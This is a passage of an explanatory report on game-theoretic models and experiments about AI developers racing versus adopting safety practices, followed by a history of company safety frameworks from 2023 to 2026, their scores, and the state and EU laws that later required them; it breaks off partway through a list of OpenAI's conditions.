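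Chance also matters more with few firms. Suppose all six firms skip a safety test and the critical mass is 40%. Each year, each firm has a 10% chance of trying the test for its own reasons, such as a new head of safety, and drops it if too few others join. The chance that at least three of the six try it in the same year is 1.6%, so the industry would take about 63 years on average to adopt the test. With 60 firms, at least 24 would have to try it in the same year, which has about a one in a billion chance. If all six firms already ran the test, the norm would be more durable with these numbers, because at least four would have to lapse in the same year. The chance of that is 0.13% if each firm has a 10% chance of lapsing each year.

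These figures assume that the firms act independently. Real developers follow the same news and hire from the same pool of researchers, so several may well change course at once, which would make both states shorter-lived. A small industry can therefore flip without any committed minority, so a single flip is weak evidence that a minority caused it.

### Critical coalitions

When firms are unequal, the outcome depends on which firms switch as well as how many. Heal and Kunreuther (2004), in *Interdependent Security*, call the smallest group whose switch would move the rest the minimum critical coalition, and show that it is also the cheapest group that could do so. They had been studying airline security after the September 2001 attacks, where an airline gains more from spending on security if other airlines spend too.

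Heal and Kunreuther's *Social Reinforcement* (2007) illustrates the idea with a ten-player game. A player who stays put earns a fixed amount, and a player who switches earns 1 for every other player who has switched. If staying put earns 0.5, nobody wants to go first, because the first to switch earns nothing. But once anyone has switched, the others can earn at least 1 by following, so they all do. Any single player can therefore tip the group by accepting a loss in the first round. If staying put earns 4, tipping the group takes five players.

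Now suppose that staying put earns player 1 0.91, player 2 twice as much, and so on up to player 10, who earns 9.1. If player 10 switches, player 1 can earn 1 by following, which is more than 0.91, and the others then join one at a time, as in Granovetter's crowd. No other player can move the whole group alone. If player 5 switches, for example, players 1 to 4 follow, but players 6 to 10 stay put.

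Player 10 is also the only player with no lasting reason to switch. With these numbers, player 10 earns 9 when everyone has switched and could earn 9.1 by switching back, after which the others would switch back too. So that state is not an equilibrium, although Heal and Kunreuther treat it as one. For the switch to last, player 10 would have to be committed to it, or the others would have to pay player 10 slightly more than 0.1, which they could easily afford. Among AI developers, the firm whose switch would bring in the rest may likewise be the market leader, which probably earns the most from current practice.

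Early adopters can also make a practice cheaper for those who follow. In one of Heal and Kunreuther's examples, the United States adopted unleaded petrol first and bore the fixed costs of redesigning engines and refineries, which made it easier for other countries to follow. Petrol stations in parts of Italy sold unleaded fuel before the law required it, because German tourists needed it. AI developers that publish their testing methods may similarly lower the cost of testing for others, though not the cost of a delayed release.

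### Choosing between a dilemma and a tipping game

A group whose game has no tipping point can sometimes change the game. Barrett and Dannenberg (2015), in *Tipping versus Cooperating to Supply a Public Good*, tested whether people would make such a change. They put 300 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of five and had most groups vote on which of two games to play. The table shows what a player earned per round.

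| Other players who contribute | Dilemma: contribute | Dilemma: defect | Tipping game: contribute | Tipping game: defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 4 | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 8 | 11 | 6 | 5 |
| 4 | 10 | 13 | 8 | 5 |

Defectors share in what the others provide in the dilemma but get nothing from it in the tipping game, so in the tipping game contributing is better than defecting once three others contribute. But contributing also costs 2 more than in the dilemma, so each member earns 8 instead of 10 when everyone contributes. The groups voted publicly four times and played five rounds after each vote.

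All 20 groups began with the dilemma, and ten never chose anything else. Among groups playing the dilemma, contributions fell from 62% in the first round to 5% in the twentieth. Every group that tried the tipping game reached full contribution. Public voting probably helped, because a player who had voted against the tipping game could see that at least three others had voted for it, and three contributors were enough to make joining them worthwhile. In another 20 groups, contributing cost no more in the tipping game than in the dilemma. Eleven of them chose the tipping game immediately, and the other nine chose it at the second vote.

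Groups that had cooperated relatively well in the dilemma were less willing to leave it, and they probably ended up poorer as a result. Barrett and Dannenberg acknowledge that the groups that switched may have had different kinds of members. However, most players who voted for the dilemma but were outvoted earned more after their group switched than before.

These groups had little trouble coordinating once they had a game that could tip, even without any committed players. They struggled to accept a game with a lower best outcome. Developers would face a further problem, because they can withhold only some of the benefits of safety from a defector. Those that cooperate could share test results only with each other, or persuade large customers to require a safety certificate, but a defector would still benefit if their precautions prevented a disaster.

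### Safe and unsafe developers in a race

In a race, a careful developer loses time as well as money. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models two developers competing for a large prize, such as the lead in some branch of AI. Safe development has a cost in every round. Unsafe development avoids that cost and is 1.5 times as fast, but it may end in a setback that wipes out everything the developer has earned. The developers belong to a population of 100 and tend to copy others who have earned more. Some always develop safely, some never do, and the "conditionally safe" ones start safely and then do whatever their rival did in the previous round.

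When the prize is close, it outweighs everything else. Two developers split it whether both are safe or both are unsafe, but the unsafe pair gets there 1.5 times as fast, so they earn 1.5 times as much per round if they avoid a setback. If the risk of a setback is p, two developers do better if both are safe when 1 > 1.5(1 − p), or when p is above one third.

But a safe developer gets none of the prize if its rival is unsafe. Suppose the rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. A safe developer then gets half the prize half the time, or a quarter on average. An unsafe developer gets the whole prize half the time and half of it otherwise, or three quarters on average. Its speed raises this to 1.125 times the prize. Safety is the better choice only if the risk of a setback is above 78%.

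Han and colleagues therefore distinguish three ranges. Below 33%, unsafe development spreads, and developers earn more because of it. Between 33% and 78%, unsafe development spreads although they would all earn more if everyone were safe. Above 78%, safe and conditionally safe developers prevail. Conditional safety makes little difference when the prize is close, because a developer that copies an unsafe rival one round late has already fallen behind. These comparisons count only the developers' earnings, so they don't show that unsafe development below 33% is good for anyone else.

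The same payoffs also imply a critical mass, the share of safe developers above which a developer does better by being safe. The next table gives this share, calculated from Han and colleagues' payoffs without the small earnings that come before the prize.

| Risk of a setback | Better for both developers | Critical mass of safe developers |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Unsafe | None |
| 50% | Safe | None |
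| 70% | Safe | 82% |
| 80% | Safe | 43% |
| 90% | Safe | 18% |

Above 67%, a population of safe developers can sustain itself, and so can a population of unsafe ones. At 78%, the limit given by Han and colleagues, the critical mass is exactly half the population.

The unsafe state remains stable at high risk because the model makes the doubtful assumption that a safe developer does not get the prize when its unsafe rival wins and then suffers a setback. At a risk of 90%, a real developer that stayed safe could expect to outlast an unsafe rival nine times out of ten. If it then collected the prize, staying safe would be the better choice whatever the rival did, and there would be only one stable state.

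Han and colleagues found that with more than two teams in each race, the dilemma range grew and the range in which safety prevailed disappeared. One unsafe team is enough to beat all the safe ones. If each of five rivals has a 50% chance of being safe, the chance that all five are safe is only 3%. Six safe developers would each get a sixth of the prize, but a lone unsafe one could take all of it, so general safety would last only if the risk were above 89%. Even then, a committed minority could not bring about general safety, because a safe developer gets no share of the prize until every rival is safe too.

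When the prize is a million rounds away instead of a hundred, the earnings from each round matter more than the prize, and safe strategies usually prevail. If the risk is also low, the problem is reversed, and developers stay safe even though they would all earn more by taking chances.

### Unequal influence

Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, placed up to 1,024 of these developers in networks, where they raced against their neighbours and copied them. On a grid where every developer had four neighbours, almost nothing changed. In networks where a few developers had very many neighbours and most had few, unsafe development became much rarer in most cases where the prize was close.

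Cimpeanu and colleagues then committed the best-connected developers to safety, beginning with the one that had the most neighbours. When the prize was distant, that one developer, 0.1% of the population, was usually enough to make everyone act safely, even at low risk, when developers would have earned more by acting unsafely. When the prize was close and the risk was 50%, committing a few of the best-connected developers still increased safety sharply.

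The effect of unequal connections almost disappeared when Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's payoff by its number of neighbours, as it did in Cardillo and Masuda's networks. The effect probably matters little among six leading developers that all compete with one another. It may be more relevant to the wider industry, if many smaller companies copy the practices of a few large ones.

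### An experiment with pairs of volunteers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 volunteers recruited online played a similar race in pairs, each in the role of a company. In every round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. A player who chose safe development earned 1 point if the rival was also safe and 0.6 if the rival was unsafe. A player who chose unsafe development earned 2.4 points against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and the players never knew which round would be the last.

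The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players won 50 each. But a winner could lose everything to a setback. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds the winner had played unsafely, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had played half the rounds unsafely faced a 30% risk. Losers faced no risk and kept the points they had earned during the game.

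The table shows what a player could expect from a nine-round race between players who never changed their choice, calculated from these rules.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

At 10%, unsafe play is better against either kind of rival. At 60% and 90%, each player does best by matching the other, as in a stag hunt. At 90%, however, a player whose rival is always unsafe can do better than matching by losing narrowly. Playing one safe round and then eight unsafe ones earns 16.6 points with no risk of a setback.

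This option largely explains why theory predicted a sharp change between the two higher risk levels. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Fernández Domingos and Han's evolutionary model, at its main setting, 98% of choices are unsafe at a maximum risk of 60% and only 2% at 90%. The volunteers were about equally unsafe at both levels. Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han had registered their prediction that higher risk would lead to safer play. They had also predicted that volunteers who took more risks in a separate gambling task would play less safely. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10% condition later.

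They then looked for other patterns and found that the best predictor of an unsafe choice was the rival's previous move. When a volunteer had just played safe and was level in the race, the odds of playing unsafe next were about 1.9 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe. Volunteers whose first move was unsafe also tended to play less safely later.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker, despite the paper's title. After a round in which both players had been safe, each step ahead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not in another. The same estimates imply that being ahead slightly raised those odds for volunteers who had just been unsafe against a safe rival. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that these associations don't prove that one move caused the next.

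Volunteers who match their rival's last move behave like conditional contributors, and a critical mass could form among such players. But nobody in the experiment was committed to playing safely, so it did not test whether steady restraint leads a rival to play safely too. Safety was also not a public good in this race, because a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk.

### Language models in the same race

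In August 2026, Pham and colleagues tested whether language models playing the race would show the switch that the volunteers had not shown, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. When the instructions described a technology race, the model played safe every time at all three risk levels. When the instructions kept the same rules but told a different story, its share of unsafe choices rose to as much as a third.

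This is poor evidence about strategy, because the model often could not follow the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and the expected payoff 17%.

Pham and colleagues also compared seven other models with the human volunteers, who chose unsafe development in 56% of the first five rounds. The models' rates ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average at 54%, but similar averages can come from different behaviour. The rival's last move best predicted the volunteers' choices, while the level of risk mattered most for two of the Gemini models. In races between three to five players using two small OpenAI models, unsafe play did not rise or fall steadily with the number of players.

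### Racing and pacing

Falling behind has different consequences if the leader's speed endangers everyone. Fudenberg and Koh published a model of this race in the month when Anthropic's chief executive called for slower AI development. In the model, two identical firms each choose a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (the maximum) and can change it at any time. A firm's capability is the total distance it has covered. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1 and outside either firm's control. The safety threshold is the point that safety knowledge has reached.

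The hazard, or the rate at which disasters occur, depends on the more capable firm. It is zero while that firm is at or below the safety threshold, positive once the firm passes it, and may grow the further the firm goes beyond it. A pause does not remove the hazard at once, because existing models remain dangerous until safety knowledge catches up with them.

A disaster ends both firms' profits forever. Until then, each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profit by a, and each unit of its rival's capability lowers it by a smaller amount, b. When both firms advance by one unit, each firm's profit therefore rises by a − b.

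Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. When the firms race, both always go at full speed. When they pace, what they do depends on where they are:

- If they are level at the safety threshold, both advance at speed g and run no risk.
- If they are level and somewhat above the threshold, both pause until safety knowledge catches up.
- If they are level and far above it, waiting would cost too much, and both race.
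- If one is behind, it races to catch up, while the leader decides when to slow down and let it.

Let h be the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth as much as it is under the actual hazard. By racing instead of pacing, the two firms go faster by 1 − g, and their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(a − b). If h is less than that increase in growth, they race, because racing is worth more to them than pacing.

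If h is larger, both firms would prefer to pace together. But if the rival will race whatever happens, a leader that slows to speed g loses (1 − g)a in profit growth, so slowing down is worthwhile only if h is greater than (1 − g)a. Between the two limits, each firm should race if the other always races and pace if the other paces.

| Effective hazard | With g = 0.5, a = 2 and b = 1 | Which patterns are equilibria |
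|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(a − b) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| Between the limits | 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)a | Above 1 | Pacing only |

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, h is 0.9. By their formulas, two firms level at the threshold each get 0.40 per unit of current profit if both pace and 0.34 if both race, so each would be about 16% better off if both paced. Suppose one firm has a small lead and slows down until its rival catches up. If the rival then paces as well, neither firm runs any further risk. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for a short period of safety. It earns 0.3396, which is only 1.5% less than the 0.3448 it would have earned by racing from the start, but that difference is enough to make it race.

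Faster progress in safety knowledge, a greater hazard and more patient firms all favour pacing. But when the hazard grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety knowledge advances almost as fast as the firms can.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

Firms can sustain pacing if each threatens to race forever once the other speeds up, but they can only respond to what they see. In an extension of the model, a firm's progress stays hidden until it deploys the result, after a lag L. A firm that secretly races during the lag builds a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival can react. The rival then races too but can never close the gap.

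If the hazard always stays below (1 − g)a, pacing in the middle range therefore survives only when the lag is short enough. With the numbers used above, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives a maximum lag of 0.61 units of time for a constant hazard of 0.9, but only 0.09 for a constant hazard of 0.6. Firms that see less danger in racing need to learn about each other's progress much sooner. Above the middle range, the lag does not matter because pacing is in each firm's interest even if nobody would retaliate.

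Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the firms, such as METR, could shorten the lag by reporting on models before release. Each firm would benefit from being watched if that persuaded its rival to pace. But even with no lag, racing is still an equilibrium in the middle range, so monitoring can protect an agreement to pace but does not by itself create one.

### Why two equilibria are not enough for hysteresis

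Suppose the effective hazard in this example rises slowly from 0.3, and the firms keep their current strategy until it is no longer an equilibrium. They race until the hazard passes 1 and then pace. If the hazard then falls, they keep pacing until it drops below 0.5. At 0.8 they would therefore race on the way up and pace on the way down, which is hysteresis.

Fudenberg and Koh's model identifies which patterns are equilibria, but when there are two, it leaves open which one the firms choose. It doesn't assume that firms continue as before. If each firm came to expect the other to pace, perhaps after a joint announcement, both could switch immediately with no change in the hazard. In Hintze and Adami's 2012 model, by contrast, players copy what already exists, so past behavior carries over automatically. Identifying the equilibria can't show whether old expectations hold rival developers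 back, which depends on the developers themselves.

History does affect firms' choices in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Firms that have raced far above the safety threshold may find that waiting for safety knowledge is not worthwhile, even if they would have paced from a lower starting point. This is not hysteresis, because their past racing has also changed their present circumstances.

A racing industry may also be in the lower range, where there is no lock-in to break. Like r in the public goods game, h reflects only what the firms stand to lose, so it could be below 0.5 even if the danger were intolerable for the public.

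### From two firms to six

With two identical firms, each is half the industry, so neither is a minority. Each firm also has only one rival to watch and persuade. If one of six firms slows down, each of the other five has to consider what the remaining four will do.

The hazard also depends only on the most capable firm. If the model had six firms, a committed group at the back of the field could pace its development forever without reducing the hazard. A committed leader could keep the industry at the threshold, but only until its fastest rival caught up. A critical coalition would therefore have to include the leader and every firm close enough to overtake it soon. The two or three firms most willing to slow down may not be the ones that are ahead.

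A single firm has more influence in a model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, firms in the model divide their resources between speed and safety. If one credibly commits to going more slowly, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. A single firm probably matters more here because firms can adjust by degrees, so when one slows down, it becomes worthwhile for the others to slow a little too. The effect may then grow gradually with the size of the commitment, without a tipping point, and could fade if the firm backed out.

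The race in this model also becomes riskier as more firms enter. Polborn's 2025 model gave the opposite result when the prize was small compared with the catastrophe. Whether six developers are harder to slow down than two therefore depends on how much they expect to gain by winning.

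## The spread of safety frameworks, 2023 to early 2026

None of these models was based on records of what real AI developers did. Among safety practices, the spread of safety frameworks is the easiest to follow. A safety framework is a developer's published policy for testing its models for severe risks and responding to any it finds. Most frameworks set thresholds. A model reaches one of OpenAI's thresholds if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI promises not to release a model that reaches this threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, according to the December edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A developer can write such a policy with little effort, but may have to hold back a finished model to follow it.

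### From one framework to twelve

METR, which also evaluates models for developers, proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September.

| Date | Developers that published | Total |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | 1 |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | 2 |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | 3 |
| Summer 2024 | Magic, Naver | 5 |
| Early 2025, mostly February | Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI (as a draft), Nvidia | 12 |
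| Rest of 2025 | None | 12 |

Most of the companies that later published safety frameworks had promised to do so. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company undertook to publish a framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The full text is in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents, as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The companies agreed to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable and to explain how they chose them. In the extreme case, they promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

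Four more companies, 01.AI, Magic, Minimax and Nvidia, later brought the number of signatories to twenty. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six signatories that had not published a framework:

- 01.AI, Minimax and Zhipu AI, all from China
- Mistral AI, from France
- the Technology Innovation Institute, from the United Arab Emirates
- Inflection AI, from the United States

The other two signatories, IBM and Samsung, are not in METR's count of twelve. IBM summarised its existing practices without writing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

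The count was twelve in both March and December 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to 3 June 2026, found that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework. The institute was also urging Mistral to publish a full one. Alibaba and DeepSeek, which never signed the Seoul commitments, had no published framework either. The index did not cover the other four companies on METR's list, so twelve out of twenty remains the best available figure.

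### A nucleus or a deadline

Eleven companies followed one pioneer within eighteen months. Among the twenty signatories, adoption rose from 15% in May 2024 to 25% that summer and 60% by March 2025, and then stopped. The rise resembles growth from a nucleus, but the plateau doesn't fit Hintze and Adami's 2012 model, which has no stable state at 60%. In that model, a group that has passed the critical mass keeps growing until nearly everyone has joined.

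The twenty signatories may be the wrong group in which to look for a tipping point. Nine of the eleven American signatories published a framework, counting Google DeepMind as American, but only three of the nine from other countries did. American developers compete for the same researchers and customers and answer to the same politicians and journalists. If the norm exists only among them, nearly all of them adopted it, and the fact that adoption stopped at 60% of all signatories is not evidence against a tipping point.

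The publication dates fit a summit deadline better than they fit early adopters persuading the rest. After a gap of several months following the summer of 2024, seven companies published around the time of the Paris summit. If the growing number of adopters had been persuading the others, new frameworks should have appeared more and more often, without a long gap after the fifth. Earlier frameworks also came out close to summits. Anthropic published less than two months before the first summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. In a statement about the Paris summit, OpenAI describes its framework as following Bletchley. Google DeepMind published a few days before the Seoul summit.

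But the deadline carried no penalty, and the companies that missed it suffered no known consequences. The French hosts also showed little interest in it. According to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, the official programme left out discussions of risk, and participants presented company safety frameworks in hotels around the city. All the signatories had the same deadline, so it cannot by itself explain why American companies were so much more likely to meet it.

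The two explanations are compatible. A public promise by sixteen companies on the same day is one way for a group to pass a critical mass. Barrett and Dannenberg's volunteers did something similar when they could see one another vote for the tipping game. A company that signed in Seoul could expect most of its main rivals to publish too, so it risked less by keeping its word. Separating the effect of the promise from that of the deadline would require knowing whether a company such as Amazon would have published if its rivals had not signed. Internal records from 2024 might show this, but no company has released them.

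### Expected laws and free templates

Companies may also have been preparing for regulation. A developer that expects a law to require a framework loses little by writing one early, and doing so may influence the law's requirements. In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most powerful models to adopt safety protocols. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, but wrote in his veto message that "Safety protocols must be adopted", according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

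The Californian bill was probably not the main reason companies published, since seven of the twelve did so in the months after it was vetoed. The EU's AI Act may have mattered more to them, because it was already in force and its duties for general-purpose models were due to begin in August 2025. However, Mistral did not publish a framework, even though it is based in the EU.

Developers' anticipation of legislation explains their later revisions better than it explains their first frameworks. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published and updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached in 2026. All five already had frameworks. Existing frameworks also influenced legislation. In *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the California Legislature gave as one reason for the law that the major developers had already made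 frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported enough.

Imitation that took little effort could have produced the same count. METR offers example frameworks that any company can adapt, including one for developers not yet at the frontier. The UK's AI Security Institute included in a conference agenda the question of what resources would help companies without a framework. A company could therefore copy the outline of someone else's framework and leave out anything that might delay a product.

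METR checked how closely the later frameworks resembled the first three, which contain every element in the next table. The table shows how many of the nine later frameworks contain each element, based on METR's lists. The March figures come from METR's earlier edition.

| Element | March 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Plans for updating the framework | 9 | 9 |
| Safeguards on released models | 8 | 9 |
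| Internal or external oversight | 7 | 9 |
| Protection against theft of the model | 8 | 8 |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 6 | 6 |
| A schedule for testing | 6 | 6 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 5 | 6 |
| Conditions for halting development | 4 | 5 |
| Tests that draw out a model's full abilities | 4 | 4 |

All nine followers promise to update their frameworks, which commits them to very little. Only five say when they would halt development, which is probably the most demanding promise on the list. We would expect this pattern if companies copied the promises that were easiest to make. But the similarities are weak evidence of copying, because the Seoul commitments asked for many of the same elements. Imitation also doesn't explain why six signatories published nothing, since they had access to the same templates.

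A better test is whether the demanding provisions spread too. A company that only wants to look like its rivals should copy just the provisions that are easy to meet. If each new adopter made real compliance more worthwhile for the others, the demanding provisions should also have become more common. Between March and December 2025, METR added xAI to its list of frameworks with conditions for halting a release, and Nvidia to its list of those with conditions for halting development. Two additions are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

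### How much the frameworks promise

Two assessments measured how demanding the frameworks are. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), written at the non-profit research organisation SaferAI, compared all twelve with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It used 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups: finding risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the company's decisions about them.

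One criterion, for example, is whether the company states the maximum risk it is willing to accept, such as a number of deaths from a biological attack. A framework scored 0% on a criterion if it didn't mention the subject, 50% if it covered it moderately well, and 100% if its coverage was exemplary. Wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than "we will". One researcher scored the first three groups of criteria and another scored governance, and two more then checked all 780 scores for consistency.

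The Future of Life Institute's index covers nine companies. Its panel of seven experts graded each company in six areas, including safety frameworks. The panel did its own grading, but it used SaferAI's list of indicators and drew on SaferAI's evidence, so the two assessments are not fully independent.

| Developer | SaferAI score | Future of Life Institute grade for frameworks, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
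| Anthropic | 34% | B− |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| G42 | 24% | Not graded |
| Meta | 21% | C− |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 18% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 18% | Not graded |
| xAI | 16% | D |
| Nvidia | 16% | Not graded |
| Magic | 11% | Not graded |
| Naver | 10% | Not graded |
| Cohere | 8% | Not graded |
| Z.ai | No framework | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | No framework | D− |
| DeepSeek | No framework | F |
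| Mistral | No framework | F |

The median SaferAI score was 18%. Ten of the twelve frameworks explain reasonably well how the company decides whether to go ahead with a model. But no company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and seven scored zero on internal audits. All twelve scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

Low scores were to be expected, because Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose a standard that older industries took decades to develop. To see what was already feasible, they combined the best provision that any of the twelve companies had adopted on each criterion. The combined framework would score 54%, three times the median, because companies mostly had not copied one another's best provisions, although they could have. The gap was widest for governance, where the combined framework would score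 75% and the median was 20%.

The first three developers to publish scored 29% on average, and the nine that followed scored 16%. This fits the idea that later companies copied an outline, but the gap may also exist because the first three are among the richest developers and have had longer to improve their documents. Anthropic had revised its framework three times by May 2025, according to METR's *Published company policies*. G42's score, the highest among the followers, should be treated with some caution because SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework.

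The rankings depend on what the assessors count. Stelling and colleagues placed Meta just ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta's document makes more explicit commitments, while the Future of Life Institute's panel put Google DeepMind ahead. The panel graded xAI, which had published a framework, only slightly higher than Z.ai and Alibaba, which had not. The institute attributes those two companies' ratings largely to Chinese regulation, although DeepSeek is subject to the same regulation and received an F.

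### Compliance or defection

Whether the industry complies with the norm depends on what the norm is. The next table applies five possible definitions to the twenty signatories.

| A company complies if it has | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any published framework | 12 | 60% |
| A framework with conditions for halting a release | 9 | 45% |
| A framework with conditions for halting development | 8 | 40% |
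| A SaferAI score of at least 20% | 5 | 25% |
| A SaferAI score of at least 50% | 0 | 0% |

In Hintze and Adami's model, the critical mass is 40% when r is 4 and every contributor fines every defector. The AI industry would be above, at or below that level, depending on the definition. Someone could use the first row to argue that a committed minority had tipped the industry, or the last to argue that defection was locked in.

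A developer that writes a framework but releases its models on the same schedule it would have followed without one has contributed little more than staff time. In the public goods game it would count as a defector, much like a chemical company that joined Responsible Care without cutting its pollution faster. A developer that delays a single dangerous model because of its framework makes a real contribution, even if the framework scores badly.

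Documents cannot show which of these a company is doing because, as Stelling and colleagues note, it may do more than it publishes or less than it promises. For example, xAI followed the norm of publishing a framework, but it broke a commitment in that framework, and the norm of testing openly before release, when it released Grok 4 without sharing test results.

Even a weak framework can matter, because employees and journalists can point to a broken promise more easily than to a general lack of care. Publishing a framework may therefore make defecting later more damaging to the company. That effect weakens if the company can rewrite the promise, as several developers have since done by making their commitments to pause depend on what their rivals do. Showing that frameworks change behaviour would require evidence that developers delayed or withheld models because of their frameworks.

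### When the law began to require frameworks

Frameworks have since become compulsory for the largest developers in several places. The table sets out the main rules.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | European Union: AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to have a framework | Developers of very large models with annual revenue above $500 million | Developers of very large models with annual revenue above $500 million | Providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" |
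| What they must disclose | The framework, and a safety report with each new model | Safety plans, transparency reports and serious incidents | A framework for the EU's AI Office, if they follow the code of practice |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

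California's law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It covers catastrophic risks, defined as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A large developer's framework must describe its thresholds, safeguards and use of outside assessors, among other things. The developer must review the framework every year and, if it makes an important change, publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. The law has been in force since the start of 2026, as National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) notes.

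New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and, on 27 March 2026, signed amendments that brought it closer to California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The amendments cut the maximum fines to a tenth (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*). The final version requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours but omits a requirement for outside audits (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*).

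In the European Union, a company can show that it meets the AI Act's duties by signing a code of practice. Signatories must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. The Californian law requires developers to describe how they define their thresholds, but lets them choose where to set them.

California can also fine a company for failing to follow its own framework. This gives developers a reason to keep their promises, but also another reason to promise less. A company that writes "we will delay the release" risks a fine if it doesn't, and it could probably avoid that risk by writing "we may consider a delay" instead. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is still legally unclear what would count as a violation.

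The American fines are probably large enough to make a company publish a document, but too small to make it delay a model. Suppose a delay for safety tests costs $100 million and, as in the public goods game with r = 4 and groups of five, the developer gets back 80% of that in benefits. Skipping the tests then saves it $20 million. California's maximum fine for one violation, $1 million, is a twentieth of that. A European fine of 3% on a developer with a turnover of $10 billion would be $300 million, so the expected fine would exceed the saving if the chance of having to pay it were above one in fifteen. This assumes that skipping the tests breaks the law, which depends partly on what the developer promised.

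These penalties also differ from the fines in Hintze and Adami's model. An attorney general can sue a developer whether or not its rivals comply, and the rivals do not pay for the lawsuit. New York comes closest to an exception, because large developers there must pay assessments that fund oversight, according to MultiState. But they owe the money whether or not they want a rival punished, so complying developers cannot save it by leaving enforcement to others.

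A large developer in California now has a reason to publish a framework even if every rival stops, so compliance since January 2026, even if universal, is poor evidence that the norm sustains itself. The voluntary period lasted only from September 2023 until the European duties began in August 2025. None of the twelve companies withdrew its framework in that time, but seven of them had published only in early 2025, about half a year before the period ended.

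Repeal of the state requirements could provide a better test. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes. If federal action removed the requirements and developers kept their frameworks, the norm might be holding by itself. Developers might also keep them to satisfy European regulators, so the most informative companies would be those that do no business in the EU. Developers with less than $500 million in revenue already offer a smaller test, because the American laws do not require them to have a framework.

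## From unilateral to conditional commitments, April 2025 to summer 2026

Several of the twelve companies with safety frameworks made their promises depend on what their rivals did. OpenAI did so on 15 April 2025, in a new version of its Preparedness Framework. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that kind of risk. It set itself four conditions for doing so:

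1. It has rigorously confirmed that the rival's conduct has changed the risk.
2. It judges that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
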